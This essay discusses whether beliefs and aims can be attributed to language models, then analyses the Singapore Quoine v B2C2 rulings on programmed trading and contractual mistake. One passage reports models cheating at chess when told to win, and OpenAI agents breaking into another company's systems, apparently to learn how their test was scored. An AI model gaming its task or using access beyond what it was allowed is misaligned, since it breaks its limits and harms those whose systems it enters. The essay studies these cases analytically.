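People attributed minds to chatbots long before anyone had this kind of evidence. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review the reasons. In a classic experiment, people who watched triangles and circles move around a screen described pursuit, fear and escape. In the 1960s, users credited the simple chatbot ELIZA with understanding and sympathy. Language makes the effect stronger, because until recently almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person. Freire and colleagues add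 that a newer program that keeps up the impression for longer doesn't show that the impression is correct, since it may just be a better illusion.

Surveys suggest that many users are open to the idea. In a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two thirds of 300 Americans allowed at least some possibility that ChatGPT has experiences, and people who used it more often were more inclined to say so. Allowing some possibility doesn't commit them to much, and answers depend on which mental capacity the survey asks about. List mentions a study in which the public broadly said that AI systems do not have free will.

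The answers also depend on who is answering. Freire and colleagues describe a study in which participants judged scenes of people interacting with robots. Those who tended to see spirits in objects and places judged the robots differently from those who didn't, and the effect differed between East Asian and Western participants. The robots were the same for everyone, so at least some of the variation must come from the observers.

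Sampling makes no difference to List's account, which allows a deterministic program to have free will. He cites a 2025 paper in which Frank Martela claims that some agents built on language models already have free will in a functional sense, but List doesn't say that any current system meets his own conditions.

### Three accounts of what a language model believes and wants

In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. One of their examples is the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A chatbot will say it has thought of something and answer the questions consistently. But if the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier replies. It seems never to have settled on one. At temperature 0 on a repeatable server,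 it would name the same object every time, but this wouldn't show that it had chosen the object at the start. Finding that out would require looking inside the network, as with the rhymes.

The obvious objection to the role-play account is that actors have lives outside their roles. An actor who plays Macbeth doesn't want to be king, as we can tell from what the actor does after the performance. A chatbot that plays the same helpful assistant in every conversation has no life outside the role in which it could show different aims. If the role explains everything the program does, including what it does with real files and real money, it is hard to say what would be missing from the simpler claim that the program has the role's goals.

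Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein come closer to saying this in a 2024 paper. They think that having beliefs and desires requires internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act on them. They argue from experiments on the insides of networks that language models have such representations according to each of the main philosophical theories of representation. They call the evidence on the dispositions inconclusive.

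Critics also object that models' answers aren't stable enough to show belief. A person who believes that one river is longer than another will say so however the question is put. A model that answers yes both when asked if the first river is longer and when asked if the second is doesn't seem to have a belief about which is longer. But people are sometimes inconsistent too, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs at all. It seems more sensible to ask about one belief at a time, and to attribute it only if the model's answers and actions fit it under many wordings.

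In 2025 the Australian philosopher David Chalmers proposed that researchers pursue the more ambitious goal of reading a program's attitudes from its internal activity and logging them. The log would record what the program believes and wants at a given moment, and how likely it thinks something is, such as 80%. This would answer the complaint that people merely read beliefs into behaviour, because the log would be based on the program's internal activity.

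Present methods mostly find concepts rather than the whole propositions that beliefs require. When the feature for "rabbit" is active at the line break, it could stand for a prediction that the line will end in "rabbit", a goal of ending it that way, or just rabbits. Hanna and Ameisen note that the planning features they found seem simply to represent the planned word, and are active in contexts unrelated to planning. Chalmers recognises this gap and treats it as a problem for future research. A more pessimistic critic could cite Dennett's program that "thinks" it should get its queen out early, and argue that a log could not record this belief because it has no particular location in the program.

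Researchers already attribute aims to language models, although philosophers disagree about whether they should. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some models, when told to win against a strong chess program, cheated instead of playing on. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR examined the logs of a large number of OpenAI's agents that had broken into another company's systems. It inferred that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how their test was scored.

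Such claims about a program's aim need more support than what the program wrote about itself, because written reasoning often leaves out what changed an answer. They are much stronger if the program's actions would make little sense without that aim. The best test would be to change the circumstances, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin. If agents still broke in when they no longer needed to know how their test was scored, finding that out was probably not their aim.

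## Quoine v B2C2: a court decides whose knowledge a trading program has

A court can't leave open what a program knows or intends, as philosophers can, when a case depends on it. In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore courts had to decide whether one party to a contract knew of the other's mistake, when two programs had made the contract without any person being aware of it.

Quoine ran an exchange for digital currencies such as bitcoin and ether. It also traded on the exchange, using a program that collected prices from other exchanges and placed buy and sell orders. Quoine estimated that it made about 98% of the trades that kept the market supplied with offers. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program to match. The program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin. Nobody noticed because error messages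 were turned off.

Over the next six days, traders used up the old orders. The exchange used the list of open orders, called the order book, to check whether customers who had borrowed could still repay. Late on 19 April the book had so few orders left that the exchange's software wrongly classed two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to repay. It automatically started buying ether on their behalf at the best price on offer.

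The normal rate was about 0.04 bitcoin for one ether. According to the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the software first took offers at around that rate, then a few from other traders at between 0.05 and 1. At 11.52 pm a program belonging to B2C2, an English trading company, offered ether at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin. There was nothing cheaper, so the exchange bought. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have fetched about 12 bitcoin. One of the customers had only 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange had no check for this and took more than 3,000 from the account.

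Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, because Quoine's own terms described a completed order as irreversible.

### Why the program asked for ten bitcoin

B2C2's program worked as its author, Maxime Boonen, had designed it. To set a price, it took the 20 best price levels on each side of the order book, ignored very small orders, and calculated a starting price that later steps adjusted. It would have stopped if the book was empty, because it would have had no prices to calculate from. Boonen wanted it to run day and night without supervision, so he had it always add invented prices, which he called "deep prices", to its own copy of the book. Normally they made no difference because there were better offers, but on 19 April the program had no other prices to use.

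Boonen had first used a number close to infinity as the deep price, and later one that came to about 50 bitcoin per ether. In June 2016 he gave each pair of currencies its own deep price and chose 10 bitcoin per ether for this pair. He wanted a price low enough that an exchange wouldn't reject the order, but good enough that B2C2 "would not regret it" if somebody accepted.

Quoine argued that Boonen had set a trap. Its expert simulated an empty order book and found that the program sent the offer to sell at the deep price but not the offer to buy, because the latter was worth $2.43, below a $20 minimum. The program also limited how much ether it would sell in one order, but not how much bitcoin it could receive. Boonen had also changed some of the code on 13 April, the day of Quoine's error.

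The trial judge, Simon Thorley, accepted Boonen's explanations that the change on 13 April was routine and that he had limited the ether because he considered it the riskier currency. Thorley found that Boonen knew the order book might become empty and that his program would then offer ether at 10 bitcoin. Boonen thought it unlikely that anyone would accept and had not considered in any detail how it might happen, but he hoped to make a profit if it did. Thorley called this opportunistic but not sinister.

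So Boonen could predict exactly how his program would respond to an empty book, but not that the book would empty or that another program would then have to buy at any price. Those events depended on Quoine's software and a forgotten password change, neither of which he could have learned about by studying his own code.

### The law of mistake when nobody is there

A contract normally binds people even if they made a mistake when they agreed to it. Singapore law makes an exception if the mistake concerns a fundamental term and the other side actually knew about it. If the other side should have known about it but didn't, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved improperly.

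Thorley discusses an earlier case in which an employee of an online shop accidentally changed the price of a laser printer from $3,854 to $66. Before the shop noticed, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. The buyers who sued lost because they knew the price was a mistake. That case was fairly easy because people had placed the orders, so the court could ask what they were thinking.

No one at B2C2 knew about the trades of 19 April until afterwards. If the court had decided the case on that fact alone, anyone who traded by program could have profited from any mistake, however obvious. The legal scholars Low and Mik pointed out this consequence and said it cannot be right.

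Quoine suggested imagining that the parties had met on a trading floor just before the deal, and asking what they would have known. Thorley rejected this as artificial, since the parties had chosen to trade by computer. He compared the program to a kitchen blender, which does what people set it to do. The relevant knowledge for a blender is that of the cook who puts in the ingredients and switches it on. For a trading program, he thought it must be what the programmer knew when writing it, because the programmer made it work as it did.

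### The majority's answer

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed with Thorley that the programmer's knowledge is what counts. They reasoned that a deterministic program does only what its programmer programmed it to do, so one has to work backwards from its output to the programmer's state of mind.

However, they extended the period to run from when Boonen wrote the program until the contract was made. If Boonen had heard about Quoine's fault on 15 April and left his program running to profit from it, his knowledge would have counted. The same applies to anyone else who runs the program.

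Low and Mik had objected that a programmer would have to be Nostradamus to know about a future mistake. The majority answered that the programmer need only know about the type of mistake, not its details. They asked whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and wrote the program to take advantage of this.

Boonen did not meet this description. The majority wrote that he could have known of the customers' mistake only if he had foreseen a "perfect storm" of events. The trades were therefore valid, and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them.

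Quoine also lost because the majority held that the customers were not mistaken about a term of the contract, since both programs had arrived at the price as intended. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which is a mistake about the circumstances.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, thought the majority's test was nearly impossible to meet. It required Boonen either to have foreseen these particular trades, which nobody could have done, or to have believed that every trade at his deep price would be a mistake. A programmer who has any other reason for setting the price, such as protection against a volatile market, will not believe that.

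Mance proposed asking instead whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have thought the trades resulted from anything but a serious error. He thought the answer was clearly no. At 6.15 the next morning Boonen had sent Quoine an email with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown". Boonen testified that he had also thought something incredible must have happened in the market, but Mance said this thought can't have lasted more than a second, because B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges. The majority gave the email little weight because Boonen wrote it after the contract was made, and added that it suggested he had not been expecting such an error.

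Mance would have let a court set the contract aside, rather than treating it as if it had never existed, to protect anyone who had bought the bitcoin from B2C2 in the meantime. B2C2's program had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine exchanges when Quoine reversed the trades.

The majority's answer to this kind of test was that people who trade by program agree to be bound without a last look at the terms, and could have bargained for a right to review unusual trades. Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", replied that the law of mistake exists for things people failed to provide for.

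His test would be harder to apply to less extreme prices. The exchange also bought ether that night at up to 1 bitcoin, about 25 times the normal rate, and traders might disagree about whether such a price must be an error. Mance left open what should happen if a trader ought to have recognised the error but wouldn't have.

The majority's test shows whether B2C2 had done anything wrong before the trades, and on the evidence it hadn't. Mance's test shows whether B2C2 could fairly keep the money once it knew what had happened. If the rule is meant to stop people from holding others to an obvious mistake, as the printer case suggests, Mance's test serves that purpose better.

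### Deterministic does not mean foreseen

The Court of Appeal defines "deterministic" in the usual way, as always giving the same output for the same input. It then treats this as meaning that the program can't "develop its own responses to varying conditions", which is a different property. Samuel's checkers program was deterministic, since it followed its code exactly, but it worked out its own weights. A trained Go network with fixed weights also gives the same output for the same input, although nobody programmed its responses.

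The majority's reasoning from the program's output back to its programmer is a version of Lovelace's objection. Boonen's code and the order book together implied an offer at 10 bitcoin, but the majority did not claim that he knew everything his code implied. They upheld the trades because he had not foreseen them. Their rule does assume, however, that if anyone knew of the mistake, it was the programmer or someone running the program.

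This was a reasonable assumption about B2C2. Boonen had typed in the number 10 himself and could give his reasons. He was also a director of the company and one of its two human traders. It is much less clear whose mind counts if a large team writes the program or the company buys it from someone else.

The rule also has the awkward effect of making profits safer the less a programmer thinks about what could go wrong. The court can reduce this effect by asking what the programmer ought to have known, but Singapore law also requires improper conduct.

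### If nobody had typed in the price

Suppose a company trains a trading program by trial and error in a simulated market and rewards it only for profit. Some of the simulated customers are forced to buy, as Quoine's were, and the program learns to quote much higher prices when the order book is thin. If a court asked the developers why they chose a price of 10 bitcoin, they could answer that they chose only to reward profit, not the price itself.

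The majority's rule could still work in some versions of this story. If tests had shown the developers that much of the profit came from other people's errors, they would know about the type of mistake, which is all the rule requires. The same would be true of an operator who noticed this in the trading records and left the program running. But if nobody noticed, the court would have to decide which tests a careful developer should have run. Strong players used KataGo for years without finding that it loses rings of stones, so even long use may not reveal what a program has learned.

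This table compares the two tests, assuming that the mistake is otherwise of the right kind and that no third party would suffer.

| Situation | Majority's test | Mance's test |
|---|---|---|
| Boonen as the courts found him | Trade stands | Trade can be set aside |
| The programmer sets the price to exploit mistakes | Trade can fail | Trade can be set aside |
| The operator learns of the fault and lets the program run | Trade can fail | Trade can be set aside |
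| The program learned the price and nobody expected it | Trade probably stands | Trade can be set aside |
| The market rate really has risen to 10 | Trade stands | Trade stands |

Mance's test doesn't depend on how the program arrived at a price, so it gives the same result whether the program learned the price or somebody typed it in.

The majority confined their rule to deterministic algorithms, and none of the judges decided how the law should treat learned behaviour. Thorley expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that uses artificial intelligence and could be said to have "a mind of its own". He quoted Lord Briggs, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, who wrote in 2018 that courts know how to identify the governing mind of a corporation and will no doubt be able to do the same for robots. Quoine had cited scholars who would treat trading programs as the legal agents of their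 users, but Thorley declined to say what the legal relationship is.

The judge's distinction between deterministic programs and those with a mind of their own doesn't work. By the court's definition, a language model on a repeatable server is deterministic at temperature 0 but not with random sampling. It would be strange if changing this setting also changed whose knowledge counts in a contract dispute. A more useful distinction is whether a person chose the response or the program acquired it in training.

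### The Law Commission's discussion paper

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, took up these problems in *AI and the Law* (2025), with separate sections on autonomy, causation, opacity and the "mental element", the knowledge or intention that a legal rule requires. According to the law firm Wiggin, the paper warns of "liability gaps", in which no person or company is liable for what an AI system does, and discusses how hard it can be to prove the necessary knowledge. Such a gap could arise under the majority's rule in the invented example of the learned price, because the program exploits a mistake but nobody has the knowledge that would allow a court to undo the trade.

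Lack of foresight may help defendants in other areas of law too. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* reports that someone sued for negligence might argue that an output nobody predicted breaks the chain of causation between their conduct and the harm. The paper also considers crimes that require knowledge or intent. The problem is more serious for these crimes than in *Quoine*, because a test of what a reasonable trader would have thought can justify returning money but seems a poor reason to convict someone of an intentional crime.

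One option in the paper is to make some AI systems legal persons, as companies already are. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* lists features that theorists have suggested as a threshold for legal personality, including autonomy, awareness and "intentionality". The Law Commission finds it hard to say where the line should be. MLex's *UK Law Commission highlights AI’s impact on law, potential remedies* (2025) notes that the paper doesn't propose any reforms at this stage.

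Making a trading program a legal person would settle who can be sued, but not what the program knew. B2C2 was already a legal person, and the courts still had to look for a human whose knowledge counted as the company's. If the program were the legal person, a court would have to look for the knowledge inside it, perhaps with probes like those used on chess networks, or judge it by what a reasonable trader would have known.
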